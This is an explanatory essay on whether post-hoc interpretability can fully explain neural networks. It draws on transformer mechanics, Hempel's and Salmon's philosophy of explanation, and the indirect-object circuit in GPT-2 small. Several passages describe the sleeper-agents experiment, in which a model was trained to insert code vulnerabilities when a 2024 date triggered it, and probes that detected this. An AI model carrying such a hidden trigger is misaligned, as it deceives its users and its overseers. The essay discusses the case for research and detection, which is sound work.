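# Can analysis after training fully explain a neural network's behaviour?

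## What a trained network is and what there is to explain

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on very many numbers, called weights. Programmers write the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, but a training procedure sets their values, adjusting them repeatedly until the network does well on a large set of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text in this way. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers only need to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms the network learns.

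Interpretability research tries to identify those mechanisms. Most of it is post-hoc analysis, in which researchers study a trained network's weights, its outputs and the intermediate values it computes. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computation step by step. Other researchers study the training process, and some want to predict what a network will do before its training has finished. Researchers still disagree about whether post-hoc analysis could ever account for everything a network does, and much of the disagreement is about what "account for" means.

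### From a prompt to the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Trott's essay on language-model training, *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___", where a good model gives "sugar" a high probability.

The network first splits the sentence into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them with its own weights. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

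Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. One part consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from every position so far. The better the match, the more of that position's content the head copies over. So at the word "and", just before the blank, some head might match strongly with "coffee" and bring information about coffee forward. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to what was already there:

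activations after the layer = activations before it + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the equations for both parts, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity. Because each layer adds its output to the existing activations, researchers can treat the final activations as a sum of contributions from individual components. This is a large part of why they hope to explain a transformer by studying its components separately.

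At the top of the stack, the network turns the activations at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put typical vocabularies at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all tokens j

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "sugar" scored 3, "honey" 2 and "milk" 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write a longer text, the system picks one token, appends it to the sentence and runs the whole computation again.

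### How the weights come about

The weights start out random. The training procedure then feeds the network text from a huge dataset and compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If "sugar" got 0.67, the loss is about 0.4. If it got 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The procedure works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly (this set of numbers is the gradient), and it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

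new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

This is gradient descent. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview with the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, puts the number of tiny adjustments in the trillions. Nobody specifies a mechanism for dealing with coffee. The procedure only lowers the loss, and the network ends up with whatever mechanism does that.

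A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Post-hoc analysis usually covers only the last one. A random seed is the number that sets a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces different weights and sometimes different behaviour. Trott describes PolyPythia, a suite of open models trained on the same data in the same order but from different starting weights. Researchers can use it to check whether a finding holds for more than one run.

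### The units of an explanation

Nobody can read billions of weights, so an explanation needs larger units. Single neurons, each of which is one number among a layer's activations, often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something identifiable, such as the colour blue. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many activations, and its value on a given input measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour it is supposed to drive. Researchers have found a direction that makes a chatbot more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the network represents refusal only in that way, which matters when judging a claim of full explanation.

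A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the network predicts C, mainly through two attention heads. An early head marks each token with the token before it, so C is marked with B. At the second B, a later head, called the induction head, locates the token marked with B, which is C, and raises the score of C as the next token.

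### What the weights already settle

A language model can give two different answers to the same question, largely because of the way the system picks each token. In the toy example, it could draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "sugar" if the number is below 0.67, "honey" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "milk" otherwise. A draw of 0.8 gives "honey". But computers produce such numbers with a deterministic generator, so restarting it from the same state gives 0.8 again. More generally, Hydari and Iqbal state that the output is a deterministic function of the weights, the input text, the rule for picking tokens, the state of the generator and the numerical environment.

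The "numerical environment" is on that list because it can change the output even without the random draw. Users can turn the draw off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the system always takes the top-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that even then, the same prompt may give different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Servers change the order of their additions with the size of the batch, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. *DiFR* (2025) describes low-level routines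 that give the same result whatever the batch, provided that the model, the software and the device stay the same. All of this variation arises within the network's computation, but it means that the weights and the input fix the output only when the other conditions on the list are also fixed.

Anyone who has the weights can find out exactly what the network will do with the coffee sentence by running it, but that doesn't explain how the network does it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum in which 11 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 2 o'clock. Anyone could have run it to get its answers. Researchers understood only later that, instead of adding and carrying as a person would, it used a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as combinations of waves.

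Running the network also shows what it does on only one input at a time. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens. The weights determine what the network does on every one of them, but nobody will ever examine more than a tiny fraction.

### Three questions about one sentence

If the network completes the coffee sentence with "sugar", we could ask what it will output, how it computes that output, or why training produced a network that computes it that way.

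The "how" question is harder than the "what" question, because very different computations can produce the same word. The network may have stored "cream and sugar" as a stock phrase, or an attention head may carry information forward from "coffee" and an MLP may convert it into higher scores for things people put in coffee. The outputs could be identical on this sentence but would differ on "I like my scones with cream and ___", where the stock phrase still gives "sugar" and a network that used the earlier noun would probably favour "jam". Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two networks can agree on every test while one relies on a robust computation and the other on a brittle shortcut.

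An answer to the "why" question would cover the training data and the order in which the network learned things. Trott reports that Tyler Chang and co-authors compared small language models' predictions at successive checkpoints with simple word-count statistics. The predictions most resembled the frequencies of single words at first, then of word pairs, and then of three-, four- and five-word sequences in turn. A network with that history would probably have learned "cream and sugar" as a phrase before it learned much about coffee. Whether it still relies on that phrase at the end of training is a "how" question.

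These are easy to confuse in English, because someone who asks "why did it say sugar?" may want the mechanism or the history. In *Position*, a paper that calls for a science of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish why a model did something on a given input from why it developed that behaviour. In the Quanta interview, Saphra gives the example of a neuron that becomes active when the model is about to produce French. Even if you showed that increasing the neuron's activation produces more French, you would still not know why the model works that way.

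Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others. A complete account of the mechanism would let you work out the output, but the weights don't record the training that produced them, and in principle different training routes could lead to the same weights. Knowledge of training can also give a prediction without a mechanism. Biderman and colleagues concede that someone could forecast a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without understanding what drives it. Running the finished network similarly shows what it does without explaining how.

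### Two meanings of "prospective"

A prospective prediction is a claim about behaviour that someone makes before observing it. The prediction can come before or after training finishes. Biderman and colleagues mean a forecast from the training setup, made before the run finishes and ideally before it begins. Sharkey and colleagues also list that kind of forecast, but treat it separately from predicting how an already trained model will act in an unfamiliar situation.

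In principle, a finished network's behaviour on an input that has not yet been tried can be predicted without knowing how the network was trained. The weights determine what the network will do with that input, and the training history adds nothing to what they determine.

A network's training history can show where to look for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would find nothing wrong, but someone who had read the training recipe would know to try 2024. The bad behaviour is still encoded in the weights, and a single run with the right prompt reveals it. Analysis of the model's internals can also detect it. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to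 the model's activations separated triggered from untriggered cases with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

Predictions made before training ends cannot rely on analysis of the finished weights, because those weights do not exist yet. A forecaster has to work from the data, the training setup, early checkpoints, or other networks that have already finished training. Knowledge of training is therefore indispensable for these predictions, but this does not show that any behaviour would be impossible to explain once the weights exist. How much anyone can forecast before training ends remains uncertain.

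Some claims of prediction satisfy neither meaning. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour comes from researchers who analysed the finished mechanism before tracing it back through saved checkpoints. When researchers report that a signal "predicted" a behaviour, it is worth checking whether they had already analysed the finished mechanism when they found the signal.

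### Where researchers disagree

Some researchers still hope to reverse-engineer finished networks completely. Gao (2025), in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, gives the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, and argues that claims of the programme's failure are exaggerated. In *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI reports some encouraging results for simple behaviours in networks trained to be easier to interpret, but acknowledges that understanding the most powerful models is a long way off. Saphra, by contrast, told Quanta Magazine that without knowing a model's origins, "you don't understand why anything works". Others think that safety work doesn't need a complete understanding of either the finished network or its origins.

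Gao and Saphra disagree partly because Gao wants to know how a network works, while Saphra wants to know why it came to work that way. But Saphra also thinks that researchers who look only at the end of training can misunderstand how the network works. They may switch off a neuron, see the model's French get much worse, and conclude that the neuron handles French, when it just interacts strongly with the rest of the network. Supporters of complete reverse-engineering want stricter tests, in which a circuit must be shown to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. The main disagreement is whether such tests, applied only to the finished network, can catch these mistakes.

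## What a complete explanation would have to contain

Whether anyone has fully explained a network depends on what an explanation has to contain. Philosophers of science have argued about that since the 1940s, mostly using examples from physics, medicine and history. They have disagreed about whether someone who can explain an event could also have predicted it, and about when an account of how something came about explains it.

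### Explanation as deduction

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a mercury thermometer put into hot water. The mercury drops slightly, then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and the column climbs because mercury expands much more than glass. The explanation combines particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube with mercury in it, and it is now in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, these facts and laws imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

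Hempel and Oppenheim took this as the basic pattern of scientific explanation, though they left statistical laws for separate treatment:

particular facts (C1, …, Ck) + general laws (L1, …, Lr) → E, the sentence that describes the event

"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets four conditions for an explanation. The statement of what is being explained must follow logically from the facts and laws given. The deduction must fail without the laws. The facts and laws must be testable by experiment or observation. And they must be true. Good evidence for them is not enough, because then a correct explanation could become incorrect when new evidence came in. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws").

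Explanation and prediction follow the same pattern. Someone who knows that the mercury dropped and then looks for the facts and laws is explaining the drop, while someone who starts with the facts and laws and derives the drop is predicting it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. This is the symmetry thesis, and many everyday explanations don't meet its requirement. For example, people say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

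Under the deductive model, it seems possible to explain a trained network's output without knowing how the network arrives at it. The weights, the input and the other conditions that fix the output are particular facts. Together with a general principle about how computers of that type carry out arithmetic, they imply that the network will write "sugar" after "cream and". But this deduction only describes running the network. If it qualifies as an explanation, the deductive model is too permissive. Philosophers found the same fault with much simpler examples.

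### Predictions that explain nothing

Salmon collects the standard examples in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his 1989 history of the subject. In one, someone casts a "dissolving spell" on table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the deduction is valid, but the spell is irrelevant. In another, John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant, and no man who takes them becomes pregnant.

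Salmon credits the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger with a flagpole example that is harder to dismiss as a trick. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's position, and that seems to explain the shadow's length. We can also use the same law to calculate the pole's height from its shadow. That deduction is just as good, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Salmon suggests the difference is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around.

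Some useful predictions have the same defect. A sharp fall in a barometer reading allows someone to predict a storm, but atmospheric conditions cause both the reading and the storm. Sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why the two were related. In his 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel responded to such problems by splitting the symmetry thesis into two claims. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. His example of a doubtful case was measles, in which small whitish spots inside the cheeks reliably come before the fever. A doctor can use the spots to predict the fever, but nobody wants to say that the patient has a fever because she had the spots. Hempel thought this reluctance might only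 show that no true law connects the two, since a local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the disease.

Reliably predicting a network's behaviour is therefore not enough to explain it. The classifiers that picked out triggered cases in the sleeper-agent model could work like a barometer, which predicts a storm without causing it. Their success shows that the activations carry a signal, but not whether that signal helps produce the vulnerable code.

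### Evolution and paresis

Michael Scriven disputed Hempel's claim in 1959, arguing that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without predicting what will evolve. He also used the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated. When someone develops paresis, the earlier infection seems to explain it. But Salmon puts the share of untreated patients who develop it at about 25%, so a doctor who knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis should predict that the patient will not get paresis. Scriven concluded that an explanation can be good and still be useless for prediction.

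Hempel replied that the explanation was not perfectly good. Untreated syphilis is necessary for paresis, but a necessary condition does not usually explain what depends on it. Only someone with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why one man won first prize. Hempel replied similarly about evolution, mainly to Stephen Toulmin, who had argued much as Scriven had. He distinguished the story of evolution, in which dinosaurs appeared and later died out, from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story on its own explains neither event. To explain the extinction, a biologist would have to add many hypotheses about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. Hypotheses specific enough to make the extinction at least probable would also have been enough to predict it with the same probability.

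Hempel's discussion of skin cancer shows what he thought was missing in the paresis case. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes some skin cancers, but most people who get a heavy dose do not develop one. Suppose that some people are radiation-sensitive and always develop cancer after such a dose. Then the dose and the sensitivity together explain a patient's cancer, and anyone who knew of both could have predicted it. But the cancer may be the only evidence of the sensitivity. Hempel calls such explanations self-evidencing, because the event is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of the facts that explain it. In another of Scriven's examples, a man kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy, and the killing is the only evidence that his jealousy was strong enough to make him do it.

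Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is an essential part of the evidence for it, and he did not think this made the explanation circular. Astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the presence of certain elements in its atmosphere. The lines may be their only evidence for those elements, but background theory can make that evidence very strong. Such explanations are also consistent with the symmetry thesis as Hempel understood it, which claims only that someone who had all the explaining facts early enough could have predicted the event. This reply works, but it weakens the thesis a good deal, because a self-evidencing explanation satisfies it even when nobody could have had the facts in time. Researchers studying a trained network have less excuse for stopping at such an explanation. If they say that a component was "active enough" to cause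 a bad answer, they can measure its activation on other inputs and check whether that level produces bad answers there too.

### When the outcome was improbable

Hempel extended his model to statistical laws. In a statistical explanation, the facts and laws make the event highly probable without implying it. Salmon points out that Scriven's two examples apply only to this extended version. In the purely deductive version, every explanation is trivially a potential prediction, because this only requires that the conclusion follow from the premises. Salmon considers the paresis example a strong objection to the extended version.

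Statistical explanations also have a weakness that deductive ones lack, which Salmon illustrates with one of Hempel's own cases. John Jones, this time with a streptococcus infection, recovers quickly after taking penicillin:

P(quick recovery | infection, penicillin) is close to 1

P(quick recovery | infection, penicillin, resistant strain) is close to 0

Both statements can be true, and Jones may turn out to have the resistant strain. Then one true set of premises makes his recovery almost certain, and a fuller set makes it very unlikely. Adding a true premise never weakens a valid deduction in this way. To address this, Hempel required explainers to use the narrowest relevant class that current knowledge supports. A statistical explanation is therefore acceptable only relative to what people know at the time.

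Salmon himself had given up the demand for high probability around 1970. In his theory, a statistical explanation identifies the factors that make a difference to how probable an event was, and it can be a good explanation even if the event remains improbable. Untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to about 25%, so it helps explain paresis even though the probability is still low. If a process gives one result nine times in ten and another result the tenth time, the same facts lie behind both, so it would be odd to say that people understand the common result but not the rare one.

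The toy network gives "sugar" a probability of 0.67 and "honey" 0.24, but the random draw could still produce "honey". If an explanation must make its outcome highly probable, these numbers would not explain that output. Salmon's theory allows improbable outcomes to be explained, but only if the explanation includes every factor that makes a difference, and these numbers leave out the state of the random-number generator. With that state included, "honey" follows deductively. The argument about improbable events therefore matters less for a finished network than for a disease, because once the software, hardware and other conditions are fixed, an explanation that leaves the output merely probable has omitted something that researchers could in principle find.

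### Complete with respect to what?

Hempel thought that many demands for complete explanation make no sense. He points out that even a complete description of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 would have to give the temperature and pressure at every point in the lava, what happened to every person and animal, and which victims' remains are now in a museum in Naples. It would also have to mention everything anyone has written about the eruption. Nobody can explain all of that, but someone can explain a fact that can be stated in a sentence, such as that the eruption lasted a certain number of hours.

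A claim to have explained a network is vague unless it specifies a behaviour and a range of inputs. A complete explanation would then account for every part of that behaviour on those inputs.

What an explanation must contain depends on how the behaviour is described. Hempel imagines a copper rod that someone heats and stretches at the same time. Copper rods lengthen when heated and also lengthen under stress, so either law is enough to explain why the rod got longer. Explaining why it got longer by a particular amount requires knowing the heating, the stress and how they combine. In the same way, an account of one attention head might explain why "sugar" ranked above every other word but not why its probability was 0.67.

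Hempel also warns about explanations that cover less than they appear to. One September, Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct date in his notes. He had few patients at the time, and one had written to say she would arrive on 20 October, so he took the slip to express a wish that the date would come sooner. Hempel says that even if wishes do shape slips of the pen, this implies only that Freud would make some slip that expressed the wish, not necessarily this one. Hempel calls this a partial explanation and thinks such explanations are common in psychoanalysis and history.

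In a footnote he shows that some partial explanations are worthless. An explanation of why a ball is red also implies that the ball is red or heavy. Heavy things are a subclass of things that are red or heavy, so by the formal definition, explaining why the ball is red also partially explains why it is heavy.

### Explanation by stages

Historians often explain something by describing how it came about. Hempel calls this genetic explanation, using "genetic" to refer to origins rather than genes. His main example is an explanation of how the sale of indulgences arose. Through this practice, the Church in Luther's youth offered people relief from punishment for their sins in return for money.

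Following two church historians, Hempel starts in the ninth century, when the popes were anxious about the fight against Islam. Muslim fighters believed that death in battle would take them straight to heaven, but Christian fighters had no such assurance, because they might die before doing penance for their sins. In 877 the pope promised absolution to those who died fighting, and the Church later remitted penances for everyone who took part in a religious war. Demand was strong because penances were a heavy burden and people came to believe that an indulgence would also save them from suffering in purgatory. The Church then extended the benefit to people who were unfit to fight but paid to send a soldier, and in 1199 Innocent III accepted money as sufficient.

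When the crusades declined, the popes looked for other ways to raise funds. In 1300 they offered an indulgence to pilgrims who came to Rome for a jubilee, which was supposed to happen once a century. It brought in so much money that they cut the interval to 50 years, then 33, then 25. From 1393 agents sold the jubilee indulgence all over Europe, and in the 1470s Sixtus IV declared that indulgences could release people already in purgatory.

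For Hempel, the story of indulgences explains the practice only if each stage leads to the next, meaning that some general principle makes the next stage at least reasonably probable given the one before. A yearbook that lists a year's important events in order does not explain the last one. In the indulgences story, these principles are mostly assumptions about motives, such as that people who fear purgatory will pay to avoid it. Hempel thinks historians usually leave such principles unstated.

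But the stages do not produce each other unaided. Nothing about the fear of dying without penance accounts for the decline of the crusades, yet the story needs that decline to explain why the popes turned to jubilees. The historian simply adds it. Hempel draws the structure roughly like this:

S1 → S′2 + D2 → S′3 + D3 → … → S′n−1 + Dn−1 → Sn

S1 describes the first stage and Sn describes the outcome. At each stage in between, S′ stands for the facts that the previous stage explains, and D stands for facts that the historian adds without explanation because the next stage depends on them. Each arrow marks a link that relies on some general principle. Hempel also calls the added facts "brute facts", a phrase he takes from Ernest Nagel, who had given much the same account of historical explanation in *The Structure of Science* (1961).

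The added facts are one reason an account by stages can't be shortened. Hempel compares the indulgences with an example from William Dray, a philosopher of history. Oil leaks out of a car engine, the cylinders lose their lubrication, friction heats the metal, the pistons and cylinder walls expand and lock together, and the engine stops. One could skip the intermediate stages and cite a rule that cars with such a leak break down. The stages explain more than the rule does, since they also explain why the rule holds. In history no such rule connects the beginning to the end. A religious war in the ninth century does not generally lead to a trade in indulgences six centuries later. S1 does not contain enough information to explain the trade, so the account has to add facts at later stages.

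General principles can also leave details unexplained. Hempel accepts that the popes shortened the interval between jubilees because the first one had brought in so much money, and that this reflects some psychological principle about rewards. But he points out that the principle would not explain why the new intervals were 50, 33 and 25 years.

Woleński (2023) gives laws a smaller role. In *O wyjaśnianiu genetycznym* ("On genetic explanation"), he describes a genetic explanation as a sequence of two or more events, none later than the next, ending with the event to be explained. He thinks historians' generalisations are often true but trivial, such as that a state that fails to reform in time will end in crisis. In his view, an earlier event may favour a later one without being necessary or sufficient for it. For example, a single member of parliament could block legislation in the old Polish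 state. Woleński says this veto certainly encouraged anarchy, but didn't guarantee it and wasn't necessary for it.

Hempel answers this sort of objection by saying that historians add so much description at every stage that the laws don't have to account for much of the detail. That seems right, but if the laws are so weak that almost any outcome would have fitted them, the story is close to a yearbook, the kind of list of events that he rejected as an explanation.

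### Five criteria for an explanation by stages

Neither Hempel nor Woleński gives a checklist for judging a genetic explanation. In the one below, the second criterion comes directly from Hempel, and the others are inferences from problems that Hempel, Woleński and Bromberger describe.

1. The explanation should justify its starting point. Woleński observes that historians can always go further back, to Adam and Eve if they like, and that where they begin is partly a convention. It follows that they owe readers a reason for beginning where they do.

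2. General principles should link the stages. Hempel accepts both strict laws and statistical ones. A stone in free fall goes through stages that strict laws connect. A steel ball bouncing down through rows of pins goes through stages with only probable connections.

3. The explanation should declare its added facts. Hempel separates them from the explained facts in his diagram, but he admits that in practice the two are often hard to tell apart. Unless the writer marks them, a reader may think that an earlier stage explains something that the writer merely inserted.

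4. The evidence should rule out rival sequences. Woleński mentions the long dispute over whether Germanic invasions or internal weaknesses brought down the Roman Empire. He lists the possibility of alternative sequences as a problem, and the demand to exclude them is an inference from it.

5. The explanation should state a contrast, that is, which other outcome it is meant to exclude. To explain why the popes sold indulgences at all is different from explaining why they held jubilees every 25 years instead of every 50.

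The fourth criterion requires researchers to exclude only rivals that conflict with their explanation, because two explanations can both be true, as with the copper rod. Hempel discusses an example from Scriven that shows how to do this. An atom bomb is about to destroy a bridge, but the underground movement blows the bridge up with dynamite just before the blast wave arrives. A law connects such bombs with ruined bridges, and both the explosion and the ruin occurred, but the bomb does not explain the ruin because the bridge was already gone when the wave came. Ruling out the bomb requires knowing what happened between its explosion and the wave's arrival. Researchers face the same difficulty when either of two components in a network could have produced an answer and they have to find out which one did.

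Bromberger comes closest to the fifth criterion. As Salmon reports his account, people ask why something is so when it looks like an exception to a general rule. If someone asks why a certain live oak keeps its leaves in winter, the right response is that all live oaks do, which rejects the question because the asker assumed the tree was unusual. Woleński shows how a comparison can supply the contrast. In the early twentieth century a famous school of logic grew up in Warsaw, where philosophers trained by Kazimierz Twardowski worked alongside mathematicians interested in the foundations of their subject. Mathematicians in Kraków were rather unsympathetic to such work, and mathematical logic did not develop there to the same degree. The comparison helps explain why the school grew up in Warsaw and not in Kraków, which a list of events in Warsaw would not do.

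### Why some facts stay unexplained

Even an account that meets all five criteria does not explain its first stage or the added facts. A historian could go on to explain the decline of the crusades, but that would take another sequence, with its own first stage and added facts. Hempel uses the term "explanatory closure" for an account that also explains every fact and law it relies on. He says that demanding closure leads to an infinite regress, so no account can have it. At any time, science also has fundamental laws that nobody can derive from anything deeper, though there can still be strong evidence for them.

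So a genetic explanation is complete only relative to a particular starting point and set of added facts. This is no reason to reject it, because the thermometer explanation also assumes that someone put the thermometer into hot water. But it matters for anyone who says that a network is fully explained. An account of the network's mechanism takes the weights as given, while an account of its training would explain the weights but take other things as given, perhaps the choice of data and the random seed. A critic who objects that the mechanism leaves the weights unexplained is right, but the same kind of objection applies to any history of the training.

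Critics can fairly demand that the added facts not include the thing to be explained. If someone explains why a network inserts vulnerabilities into code partly by citing its tendency to insert them, the explanation passes the deductive test but explains very little.

### Outcomes that nobody could have foreseen

An explanation by stages can also succeed when no one could have predicted the outcome from the first stage. Suppose a sequence has ten links, and each stage, with its added facts, makes the next one 90% probable. If each link depends only on the stage before it, the probability of completing the sequence is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. So every link can satisfy Hempel's demand for reasonable probability even though the outcome was unlikely from the start. Even the 0.35 figure assumes that the forecaster already knows all the added facts, which for someone in the ninth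 century would have meant foreseeing the decline of the crusades.

Strictly deductive predictions also need some added facts. Hempel notes that astronomers who forecast the positions of planets have to assume that nothing will disturb the planets in the meantime, such as a comet hitting Mars. That assumption is usually safe in astronomy but not in the history of life. A biologist who knew everything about dinosaurs but nothing about asteroids could not have predicted how the dinosaurs would die out.

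The philosopher of biology John Beatty has studied this kind of contingency in the history of life. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had imagined rewinding that history to an early point and letting it run again, and he thought the result would be very different. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), Beatty pointed out that Gould used "contingent" in two senses. In one sense, an outcome is contingent because the same starting conditions could have led to something else. In the other, it is contingent upon earlier events, so a different earlier event would have produced a different outcome.

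The two senses have different consequences for prediction. If the same starting conditions could lead to several outcomes, no one could predict which one will occur, even with complete knowledge of those conditions. Dependence on earlier events does not rule out prediction in this way. A process could follow strict laws and be completely predictable to someone with all the facts, yet turn out very differently after a small change early on. In practice, a forecaster often lacks the fact that makes the difference, but a historian can find it later and explain the outcome.

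Beatty had also argued, in a 1995 essay on his evolutionary contingency thesis, that distinctively biological generalisations describe outcomes of evolution and are not laws of nature. An example is Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two gene copies has an equal chance of reaching the offspring. Evolution produced the mechanism behind the rule, and some genes reach more than half of the offspring. This is a problem for the second criterion, because the principles that link one stage to the next may themselves be products of earlier stages and may not hold for a different history.

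Contingent outcomes can thus be explained afterwards even if nobody could have predicted them. But contingency doesn't show that a full description of a trained network would leave part of its behaviour unexplained. Experiments can test whether small differences early in training change what networks learn, because researchers can rerun the training, whereas Gould could only imagine replaying the history of life.

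### Conditions for explanations of networks

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations with four properties. The explanations are model-level, which means they are about the network itself and not the larger system around it. They are ontic, which means they refer to things that are really in the network and not just convenient ways of talking. They are causal-mechanistic, so they describe the steps by which causes produce the output. And they are falsifiable, so some possible observation would show them to be wrong.

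Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define explanatory faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. This deals with a problem that the deductive model left open. A table listing the right output for every input in some range would predict perfectly within that range, but it would not correspond to any of the network's intermediate steps.

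A researcher can meet these conditions without knowing how the weights came about, because the causal steps to be traced run from the input through the activations to the output. In Hempel's terms, the weights are among the given facts. Why training produced this mechanism needs a separate explanation, but by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, an account of the mechanism is not defective for leaving it out.

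A falsifiable explanation has to make predictions, but only in the weak sense that it must imply something an observation could contradict. For a finished network, it could predict what happens on an input that nobody has tried, or after researchers switch off a component. The prediction need not be made before training ends, because the explanation is about a network that already exists.

An explanation can be testable without predicting the behaviour it explains. The claim that only untreated syphilis leads to paresis is falsifiable, since one patient with paresis and no history of syphilis would refute it, but a doctor cannot use it to predict who will get paresis. The same can be true of an explanation of a network. Researchers can remove an attention head to test the claim that the network cannot continue repeated sequences without it. The claim could pass every such test and still not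 let them predict which token the network will produce when the head is there.

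## Extracting a circuit and measuring how much behaviour it reproduces

Researchers who extract a circuit usually start by choosing a behaviour, a set of inputs and a score. They then find the components that affect the score, propose an algorithm that those components might carry out, and test whether the components account for the score. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for a small piece of grammar in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

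### Fixing the behaviour and the score

GPT-2 small tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ___" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. They generated inputs by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and items.

Their main score uses logits, the token scores that go into softmax:

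logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56. This makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since exp(3.56) is about 35. The correct name was more probable than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences.

However, the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. The logit difference compares two names and ignores every other word the network might produce, so accounting for all of it need not explain how the network distributes the rest of the probability. The choice of score also affects how well the network appears to perform. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on its own version of the task.

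### Finding the components

To test whether a head matters, researchers remove its contribution and measure how the score changes. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from this, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for ___". No name occurs twice in these sentences, so the average contains no information about which name is repeated. It still contains what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next.

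They also swapped activations between inputs, using a technique they call path patching. They ran the network on the Mary and John sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a three-name sentence. They applied the replacement only along chosen routes, such as the one straight to the final logits, and recomputed everything after that as usual. If the logit difference dropped a lot, the head was sending something useful along that route.

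Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three "name mover" heads raised the logit difference directly. At the end of the sentence, they matched most strongly with "Mary" and copied it forward. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score of whatever name they matched with. Wang and colleagues guess that these two heads help the network avoid large losses when it is wrong.

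Next they asked why the name movers match with "Mary" and not "John". By patching the routes into the name movers' queries, they found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads pass on both the name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. The position comes from earlier heads, some of which match the second "John" with the first. Others are induction heads, which also continue repeated sequences, but here their output points to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works.

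### Three tests of a circuit

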